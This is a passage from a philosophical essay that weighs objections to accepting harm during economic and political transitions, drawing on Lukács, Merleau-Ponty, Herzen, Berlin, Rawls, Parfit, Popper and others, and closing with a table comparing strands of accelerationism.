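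Lukács was more honest than Trotsky about uncertainty. He wrote that an astronomer can predict when a comet will appear, but no science can tell us that the time for socialism has come, and we can know only possibilities. But he undermines this point by saying that a socialist who sees the possibility has "no choice and no hesitation". If success is only possible, there is good reason to hesitate, because the formula gives opposite answers at a 30% and a 70% chance of success.

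Lukács ends the essay by discussing guilt. He cites a novel by Boris Savinkov, a Russian terrorist, in which murder is an unpardonable sin that someone must nevertheless commit. Savinkov's terrorist sacrifices both his life and his purity for his comrades. In Lukács's view, only a person who accepts that murder is never allowed can commit a murder that is "truly — and tragically — moral". This view rules out the comfort that Bowring offered when he called the weavers' suffering temporary, and it may make some leaders more careful, but it doesn't limit the number of victims.

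Lukács was soon in a position to apply it, as a political commissar in the army of Hungary's communist government, which took power in March 1919 and lasted 133 days. By his own later account, he had eight soldiers shot after their unit ran away from the enemy.

The tactics he favored would also have harmed workers. He rejected their "momentary material interests" as a guide and distrusted every compromise. He thought compromise weakened the will to resist, and that the ruling classes would take back whatever they conceded. The English ten-hour day was such a compromise, and it made life easier for mill workers who would never see socialism.

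### Merleau-Ponty waits for the result

In *Humanism and Terror*, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1947) tried to defend communist violence without relying on a law of history. The book was partly an answer to Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which an old Bolshevik confesses to crimes he did not commit. Merleau-Ponty argued that liberal countries had no right to feel innocent, since they practised violence in their colonies and put up with unemployment and war. He thought people could choose only between kinds of violence. He judged a society by its human relations, so he thought revolutionary violence was better than the ordinary kind if it was leading to a society in which people treat one another as human beings.

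Chiujdea explains in *Maurice Merleau-Ponty on Violence and Marxism* that, for Merleau-Ponty, history gets its direction and meaning from the common projects of people who see their situation in similar ways. A leader therefore acts without knowing how things will end, and may turn out to be guilty of results he never intended. This view is closer to Dewey's than to Trotsky's, because it leaves open whether an act was justified until its results are known.

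In practice, Merleau-Ponty was willing to trust Stalin a good deal before the results were known. He suggested that the harsh policies of the 1930s had helped the Soviet Union defeat Hitler. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that resisting the Nazis never required supporting Soviet concentration camps, and that many Russians fought in the hope that the terror would end. The military argument is also weak. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin had three of the Red Army's five marshals and most of its senior commanders shot or arrested, and the army fought badly when Hitler attacked in 1941.

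Merleau-Ponty eventually applied his own test. In January 1950 he and Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that there is no socialism when one citizen in twenty is in a camp. The true share was nearer one in seventy, or about 2.5 million people. Many of these prisoners had been in the camps since before he adopted his policy of waiting to see how Soviet communism would turn out. He gave up that policy five years later, in *Adventures of the Dialectic*.

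## What are the objections to accepting that harm?

Merleau-Ponty waited to see whether its results would justify Soviet violence, and gave up waiting when they turned out badly. Some critics think he asked the wrong question, because even a good result would not have given Stalin the right to sacrifice the prisoners' lives. Others object that the benefits of a transition are uncertain, that it uses suffering as a tool, or that the people who choose it seldom suffer the harm themselves. Another question is whether people who are not yet born can gain or lose from a transition at all.

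### Are living people building material?

The Russian socialist Alexander Herzen wrote *From the Other Shore* (1850) in response to the failure of the revolutions of 1848, which he had witnessed. In one of its dialogues, a young idealist argues that progress is the goal of history. An older sceptic calls progress a Moloch, after the god who demanded human sacrifice. He says it retreats as the workers approach and promises that all will be beautiful after their deaths. He asks whether people now alive must be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". (Caryatids are columns carved as women.) The image shows Kant's house for later generations from the point of view of the people holding it up. The sceptic thinks a goal must be nearer, and should at least include "the labourer's wage, or pleasure in the work done".

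The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin made this passage famous as a warning against sacrificing people to the future. A blogger objects in *The Invisible Future* (2025) that Berlin quoted it selectively. The same sceptic predicts a revolution that will kill the innocent along with the guilty, as the volcano did at Pompeii, and he does not mourn it. He argues that if each generation has a value of its own, it can perish without gaining anything from what comes next, as the Roman patricians gained nothing from Christianity. Both Berlin's reading and the blogger's have some support, since Herzen gave each speaker opinions he had held himself, according to a review of Aileen Kelly's biography of him in The New York Review of Books.

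Whatever Herzen meant, the blogger has found a gap in the argument. Someone can admire a meadow for its own sake and still build on it. A case against the weavers' ruin must show both that their lives were valuable in themselves and that they had a claim against the people who ruined them for someone else's benefit.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It is sensible to put up with the dentist today to avoid toothache next year, because the same person gets the benefit. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, apply this reasoning to a whole society, where the people who suffer may not be the ones who benefit. A weaver who starved in 1835, for example, did not enjoy the cheap shirts and steady wages of 1900.

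Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply on behalf of utilitarians that the people who gain are separate persons too, each with only one life. If it were always wrong to make one person worse off to benefit another, governments could not tax the rich to help the poor. The paper also repeats an argument by the British philosopher Derek Parfit against ignoring small gains. If a community of about 1,050,000 people gave one person an extra year of life instead of giving everyone else an extra minute, and did this once for each person, everybody would gain one year. Choosing the minutes every time would have given everybody two. By the same reasoning, a society that refused every railway and every cheaper cloth because each one badly harmed someone could leave everyone poorer, including the children of the people it meant to protect.

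This is a good reply to anyone who would give each weaver a veto. But in Parfit's example everyone takes a turn at giving up the year, and the minutes they gain from other people's turns more than make up for it. Handloom weavers did not take turns with mill owners. Many lost their trade in middle age, with few years left to gain from other people's losses. The argument works better for a long series of changes that each hurt different people than for one change that ruins a whole trade.

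Chappell and Meissner also point out that outweighing a harm does not cancel it. An art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others, and would still be right to regret losing it. By speaking of "temporary suffering", John Bowring invited Parliament to skip that regret. Because regret requires no sacrifice, a society that takes the people who lose out seriously would also ask what it owes them.

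Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* explains that Rawls required people to save for their successors only until just institutions were secure, and that many philosophers think his theory of saving failed. Picchio defends Rawls's later version, in which each generation should save as much as it would have wanted earlier generations to save. The first generation then saves and receives nothing, though Picchio thinks a fuller account of the reasoning removes this difficulty. The idea is still useful as a rough test. Someone who is glad that the weavers endured hardship for modern comfort should be willing to take their place in the next transition, without knowing how it ends.

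The French writer Camus argued in *The Rebel* (1951) that revolutionaries betray themselves when they sacrifice people, because a slave who refuses an order claims a dignity that belongs to everyone and so cannot treat anyone else as expendable. Camus admired Ivan Kaliayev, a comrade of Savinkov, the terrorist and novelist whom Lukács cited. In February 1905 Kaliayev chose not to bomb Grand Duke Sergei's carriage in Moscow because two children were in it. He killed the grand duke two days later, refused to ask for mercy, and was hanged. Camus concluded that killing can only be a desperate exception, and that the killer must accept death in return.

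Camus's rule is stricter than Lukács's demand for guilt, because a person who dies for each killing cannot kill on the scale of a state. It still does nothing for the victims, who in this case included the grand duke's coachman. Camus also wrote that "real generosity toward the future lies in giving all to the present". This makes more sense as a preference for things that help both living people and later generations, such as the clinics and schools that lowered death rates in Kerala, because taken literally it would rule out planting a forest.

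The claim that living people are not building material rules out treating their losses as merely part of construction, though it still allows some changes that leave people worse off.

### Certain sacrifice, uncertain reward

Isaiah Berlin objected, in a March 1988 essay in The New York Review of Books, that people certainly die for an ideal that may never be achieved. He wrote that people break the eggs and get used to breaking them, but "the omelette remains invisible".

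Isaiah Berlin gave two reasons for doubting that a final harmony will ever appear. First, people's deepest values conflict, so no society can have all of them in full. In his example, complete liberty for wolves is death to the lambs. Second, each solution brings unforeseen problems. Children who get the freedom and comfort their grandparents longed for then face difficulties created by that freedom and comfort. The idea of a final harmony is therefore false, and it is also dangerous because anyone who believes in it will accept any sacrifice to reach it.

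The arithmetic of the transition dip supports him. If the transition loses 200 points and the better society then gains 10 points a year, a society that lasts 50 years needs a 40% chance of success to break even, while one that lasts a million years needs only a one in 50,000 chance. Nobody can tell a chance that small from no chance at all, so a long enough future can seem to justify anything. Someone who wants to ban a technology to protect a million-year future could use the same calculation to justify almost any hardship for people who need the technology now.

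Defenders of harsh change can answer that the existing order harms people just as certainly, as it did those who starved in Poona for want of a railway. Berlin partly agrees. He allows that desperate situations may justify sacrifices for short-term goals, and he says the first duty of public life is "to avoid extremes of suffering", which can require action as well as caution. He objects to sacrifices for distant and untried ideals, so his argument has little force against a vaccine or a drain, whose effects people know from experience.

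The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that governments should search for the worst evils and fight them instead of building toward the greatest good. People who disagree about the ideal society can usually agree that hunger and typhus are bad. Mistakes in small reforms also become clear early. If a government changes everything at once, it cannot tell which change caused the trouble, and a plan that needs several generations will pass to people who may no longer want its goal. Popper added that one person's pleasure cannot make up for another's pain, a view close to Rawls's.

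Marxists would reply that piecemeal reform treats symptoms. Britain's abolition of slavery shows that caution can prolong an evil. When the Abolition Act took effect in 1834, it required most freed adults in the Caribbean to keep working unpaid for their former owners, as "apprentices", for up to six years. Antigua skipped this stage and freed people at once. The other colonies ended the scheme in 1838, two years early.

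But this case fits Popper's advice quite well. The abolitionists were attacking a particular evil, and they knew what life without slavery was like because most of Britain lived it. Popper's test concerns what people know, so a government that knows enough can act overnight. Nobody yet knows what life would be like under postcapitalism, still less under Land's machines.

In Fillip, the British philosopher Nina Power makes a proposal that Popper might have recognised, though she is well to his left. She wants people to start from the damage already done and work out, for example, how long it would take to clean polluted water or distribute food adequately with existing technology. Her proposal, which she calls "decapitalism", includes taking control from the present owners. Popper would worry about that, but people could at least check whether its goals had been met.

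### Is harm worse as a means?

Thomas Aquinas, writing about self-defence in the thirteenth century, observed that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. Later Catholic writers developed this into the doctrine of double effect. It permits causing a harm that would be wrong to aim at, provided that the act is not wrong in itself, the harm is neither the goal nor a means to it, and the good is large enough to justify the harm.

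Philosophers usually illustrate the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it with two bomber pilots. One destroys an arms factory, knowing the explosion will kill some people living nearby. The other kills the same number of people by bombing their houses, so that terror will make the enemy surrender. If the residents were away that night, the first pilot would be relieved, but the second pilot's plan would fail.

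The same contrast appears in transitions. A government that closes a loss-making mine to fund hospitals would be glad if every miner found a new job the next day. A party that blocks food relief so that hungry people will revolt would not want anyone to feed them. According to the doctrine, the party acts worse, even if both decisions leave the same number of people hungry.

The distinction is hard to draw. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber could claim not to intend any deaths, since he needs people only to appear dead until the war is over. Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, answered in a 1989 article that the question is whether the agent means to involve the victims in something that serves his purpose precisely because they are involved. The terror bomber does, whatever he says about their deaths, because his plan requires people to be under the bombs.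 The factory bomber does not, because his plan would work just as well if no one lived nearby.

Quinn also distinguished using people from removing them as obstacles, and thought that using them was usually worse. A company that evicts a farmer to clear a railway route is removing an obstacle, while one that publicly ruins a farmer to frighten others into selling is using that farmer. Quinn's underlying idea was that people are not available for others' purposes unless they consent.

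Real policies can fall between these cases. In May 1991, when Britain was in recession, the chancellor, Norman Lamont, told the House of Commons that rising unemployment was a price "well worth paying" to reduce inflation. Unemployment reached nearly three million by early 1993. Lamont presented unemployment as a regrettable side effect. But if inflation fell partly because workers who feared losing their jobs stopped asking for higher wages, the government was using the unemployed to reduce it. On Quinn's account, using people in this way needs a much stronger defence than closing a mine does.

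Critics of double effect find it strange that a pilot's intentions should decide whether he may drop a bomb. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, two American philosophers, argued that intentions bear on a person's character but seldom on whether the act is permissible. A family is just as hungry whether its hunger was intended or only foreseen. The doctrine can also be too comforting, because a minister can call almost any foreseen disaster a side effect.

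The political theorist Michael Walzer answered part of this criticism in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some risk to themselves. Applied to transitions, this means a government cannot excuse the ruin of a mining town as a side effect if it could have prevented it at a reasonable cost.

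The distinction also has practical consequences, which may matter more than the pilots' states of mind. People who accept harm as a side effect have no reason to oppose relief, whereas people who need the harm must oppose relief and have a reason to increase the harm if the initial amount fails.

### Did the people who paid agree to it?

One easily understood objection to transitional harm is that the people who suffer it are not the people who decided to accept it. When Parliament refused to support the weavers' wages in 1835, for example, most of the weavers could not vote.

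A defender can say that no society could get everyone's consent to a major change. Slave owners did not agree to abolition, and a single landlord could have blocked the repeal of the Corn Laws if everyone had needed to agree. Some philosophers therefore ask what people would accept if they did not know which place in society they would occupy. Chappell and Meissner also mention this reply, and think everyone would choose the arrangement with the highest average well-being. That is doubtful if the worst place is bad enough, because most people will give up something to avoid a small risk of ruin.

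People sometimes choose hardship for themselves. In 1959 Albert Luthuli, the president of the African National Congress, supported a foreign boycott of South Africa. He admitted that it would hurt black South Africans, but thought it might shorten the struggle against apartheid and said they were willing to accept that. Not all of them agreed, and he could not ask each one. Still, he would share the consequences and spoke for a movement with wide support, whereas Bowring neither shared the weavers' hardship nor spoke for them.

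Others can compensate people for a loss they did not agree to. Under a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a power loom makes 90 households in a town £100 a year better off and the other ten £600 a year worse off. The winners gain £9,000 and the losers lose £6,000, so the loom passes.

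The table shows why it matters whether the winners pay.

| | Each of the 90 winners | Each of the 10 losers |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation is possible but nobody pays it | gains £100 | loses £600 |
| Each winner pays £70 into a fund for the losers | gains £30 | gains £30 |

The loom passes Kaldor's test in both rows. His own example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, and he thought whether to compensate landlords was a political question on which economists had no special authority. The Indian economist Amartya Sen later made the decisive objection. If the winners pay, everyone is better off and the test is unnecessary, and if they don't, the fact that they could have paid is no comfort to the losers. Marc Andreessen's 50:1 ratio has the same weakness, since it shows that there is enough money to compensate the translators but not that anyone will.

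Political power also decides who gets compensation. Under the 1833 Abolition Act, British taxpayers paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The freed people received no compensation, and neither did the weavers two years later.

Germany's closure of its hard-coal mines shows that workers can be compensated during a transition. The mines employed about 600,000 people in the late 1950s, and the last one closed in December 2018. Early retirement and transfers between mines allowed the industry to shrink mostly without forced dismissals. Miners' unions had seats on company boards, so the people who stood to lose had some say in the timetable. The process took sixty years and cost taxpayers well over €100 billion, and burning subsidised coal also caused harm. Compensation of this kind is slow and expensive, and it cannot help people who have already drunk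 themselves to death after their factories closed.

### Labour, slavery and colonies

Consent is hardest to get from people outside the country that makes the decision. Srnicek and Williams complained in 2013 that capitalism had produced only slightly better gadgets, which is not the complaint of the workers who make them. Power answers in Fillip that the people who assemble the gadgets and the people who buy them are at "rather different ends" of the process, and that the modern economy's machines include sweatshop sewing machines as well as traders' terminals.

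Power also follows the Italian feminist Silvia Federici, who noticed that the automated world of Marx's "Fragment on Machines" leaves out the care of children, the sick and the old. Machines can do only part of that work. The need for care grows when a transition goes badly, since someone has to look after injured miners and old people whose clinics have closed, and women usually do this unpaid. Planners who count the hours a new machine saves seldom subtract these hours of care.

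In *Notes on Blacceleration* (e-flux, 2017), the American artist and critic Aria Dean reports that Williams called on his blog in October 2008 for a "radically inhuman" kind of person who could help overcome capitalism. Mark Fisher replied that he could not see who this would be. Dean thinks both men overlooked an answer in the history of slavery. Owners bought, sold and speculated on enslaved people, who were therefore a form of capital as well as human beings. Accelerationists argue over whether to side with humanity or with capital, but people who have been both do not fit on either side.

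Dean builds on the American theorist Frank Wilderson, who wrote that capital "was kick-started by the rape of the African continent". Historians disagree about how much slavery contributed to capitalism's growth. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery financed British industry. David Eltis and Stanley Engerman replied in 2000 that the slave trade and sugar were too small a part of the economy to have caused the Industrial Revolution. More recently, Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth found that the parts of Britain with more slaveholding wealth industrialised faster. Dean's moral point does not depend on the answer. Ships carried about 12.5 million Africans into slavery without their consent, and nearly two million of them died at sea.

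Dean's argument also makes it harder to call the harm transitional. Slavery lasted for centuries and was part of how the new order worked, and Dean thinks its logic survives in the way white society still treats black people's images and culture as free to take. If she is right, the victims were never going through a transition whose benefits would eventually reach them.

Dean understands the left accelerationists' fear of Land, which she puts as a question: "What good is a revolution if we're counted among its casualties?" But she thinks they are wrong to put the human being back at the centre, because Europeans had defined the human to exclude black people. She would rather accept the inhuman position than ask to be counted as human. This is a powerful criticism, but it is risky as a way to protect people. Abolitionists and enslaved rebels won much of their support by insisting that the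 enslaved were human, and anyone who gives up that claim loses the best-known argument against being used as someone else's material.

The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui makes a related complaint about technology itself. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he argues that every culture has developed its tools together with its own picture of the moral and natural order, a pairing he calls "cosmotechnics". China had its own until the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, when British and French forces showed how powerful their weapons were and Chinese reformers began importing European machines to survive. Hui objects to treating Prometheus as the hero of all mankind, because the story is Greek and European empires spread their technology as though it were the only kind. He sees even China's present rush into high technology, which Land admires, as speeding up a European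 project.

Colonised people did not always see it that way. Many Indian nationalists complained that Britain had built too little industry in India, and vaccines work as well in China as in Europe. Governments can also invoke national tradition to silence their own citizens, a danger Hui recognises, since he does not want a return to tradition. His best point is that it matters who chooses the technology. The Russian peasants in Marx's letter to Vera Zasulich would have picked the machines they wanted and kept their common land, whereas the weavers of Dacca had both cheap English cloth and a foreign government imposed on them.

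### Would the grandchildren have existed?

Anyone who justifies the weavers' suffering by the benefits to their descendants faces a puzzle that Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had met other people, or had conceived a child a month later, somebody else would have been born. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have existed even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

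The mills moved millions of people into towns, where they met and married people they would never have met at home. Hardly anyone living in Britain in 1900 would have existed without the Industrial Revolution. A weaver's great-grandson with a steady job that year could not truly say that the factories had made his life better than it would have been, because without them he would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

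The non-identity problem counts against the claim that a weaver who suffers when the mills arrive is suffering for the good of her descendants. If the mills had never come, she would have had different descendants, and the people who are supposed to benefit would not have existed to miss out.

The non-identity problem counts against critics of accelerationism as well as accelerationists. Suppose a reckless transition leaves a hot, crowded planet in 2200. The people living on it would not have existed without that transition, so if their lives are worth living, a wiser policy would not have been better for them. Critics therefore cannot simply say that accelerationists are harming future generations. Accelerationists cannot say that delay robs future generations either, because delay would also change which people are born.

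The problem does not arise for people who are already alive or on the way. A grandmother who accepts ten bad years for the sake of a living grandchild knows whom she is helping. But the case for a transition is weaker if only such people count. Suppose the population is steady, everyone lives to 80, and the dip of 20 points for ten years is followed by a gain of 10 points for fifty. People alive at the start would bear about 94% of the loss but receive only about 56% of the gain, because many of them would die before the end. Counting only them raises the chance of success needed to break even from 40% to 67%.

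Parfit argued that future people still count, because one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody in particular. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome whose people have a lower quality of life is worse. This seems right, since hardly anyone would dismiss the ruin of a planet because its inhabitants would not otherwise have existed. But it restores both sides' arguments only in a weaker form. An accelerationist can say that the mills led to a world of better-off people, which is a reason in favour of mills. But this does not benefit the weaver or anyone she could name, and she still has a complaint that no merely possible person has.

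People sometimes use the puzzle to argue against reparations, saying that the descendants of enslaved people would not exist without slavery and so have lost nothing by it. The philosopher Bernard Boxill, among others, gives a good answer. Enslaved people had a claim to what their owners took from them, and their children inherited that claim, just as a child may inherit wages that an employer owed to a dead parent. The claim remains even if the descendants exist only because of slavery.

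### Where each strand is exposed

The objections apply unevenly to the strands of accelerationism, mainly because the strands take different attitudes to harm.

| Strand or strategy | Attitude to harm | Objections that apply | Best escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse is better | Sought as a means | People as material, uncertain reward, harm as a means, no consent or compensation | The sufferers choose it themselves |
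| Militant accelerationism | Sought as a means, by killing | The same, with no possible compensation for the dead | None |
| Right accelerationism (Land) | Of no account | None while it only describes; nearly all once it recommends | To give up saying that the process is good |
| Unconditional accelerationism | Mostly of no account | Others pay, although relief is possible | To support relief while denying that anyone can steer |
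| Effective accelerationism | Accepted as a side effect of saving lives | Uncertain reward, compensation possible but unpaid | Better estimates of risk, and payment |
| Left accelerationism | To be prevented | Uncertain reward, and losses if the reforms come in the wrong order | Protection before automation |

"Worse is better" is hard to defend because it needs the harm. It uses the suffering of the poor as a means to revolt, which is what Quinn objected to. The benefit is uncertain, since misery has to produce a revolt and the revolt has to produce something better. If each step has a 30% chance, both together have 9%. The strategy also rules out compensation, because relieving the misery would make revolt less likely. Appeals to future people do little to justify it, as the victims are alive now and can complain. In the one respectable version, such as Luthuli's boycott, the people who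 will suffer, or leaders who answer to them, choose the hardship for a definite end. Militant accelerationists cannot use this defense, because their victims are strangers whom they kill.

These objections are harder to apply to Land. Nobody can accuse him of breaking a promise to the future, because he promises people nothing, and he does not justify suffering as a means to an end. Objections about consent and the separateness of persons assume that people matter, an assumption his theory leaves out. But he can avoid these objections only by giving up all moral claims of his own. If he says that more intelligence would be an improvement, he is asking living people to make way for something better, and Herzen's question about the caryatids applies to him as it does to Trotsky. Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim's complaint that accelerationists have stopped reasoning about human welfare fits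 Land better than it fits any other writer in the table.

The weakness of effective accelerationism is that the lives saved are an estimate and the compensation is hypothetical. Unconditional accelerationists need only admit that relief is possible. They can do so without changing their theory, though "let go" would then be a less convincing slogan.

The objections are weakest against the left strand. Srnicek and Williams do not want anyone to suffer, and a basic income would compensate people in advance. But nobody has yet run an economy of the kind they want, so its effects are uncertain. Their position is also open to objection over whether technological or social change has to come first. Power compares them with the American feminist Shulamith Firestone, who hoped in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that artificial reproduction would free women from the family. Firestone sometimes wrote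 as if science would bring the social change, and sometimes as if the social change had to come first. In vitro fertilisation arrived eight years after the book but, as Power observes, the nuclear family has not dissolved.

Srnicek and Williams write that technology and society reinforce each other. Power finds this too vague because it does not tell anyone what to do first. She adds that a campaign for a basic income would have to face police, courts and prisons, the parts of the state that remain when governments cut welfare. If those institutions defend the owners of the machines, they will lengthen the gap between the job losses and the first basic income payment.
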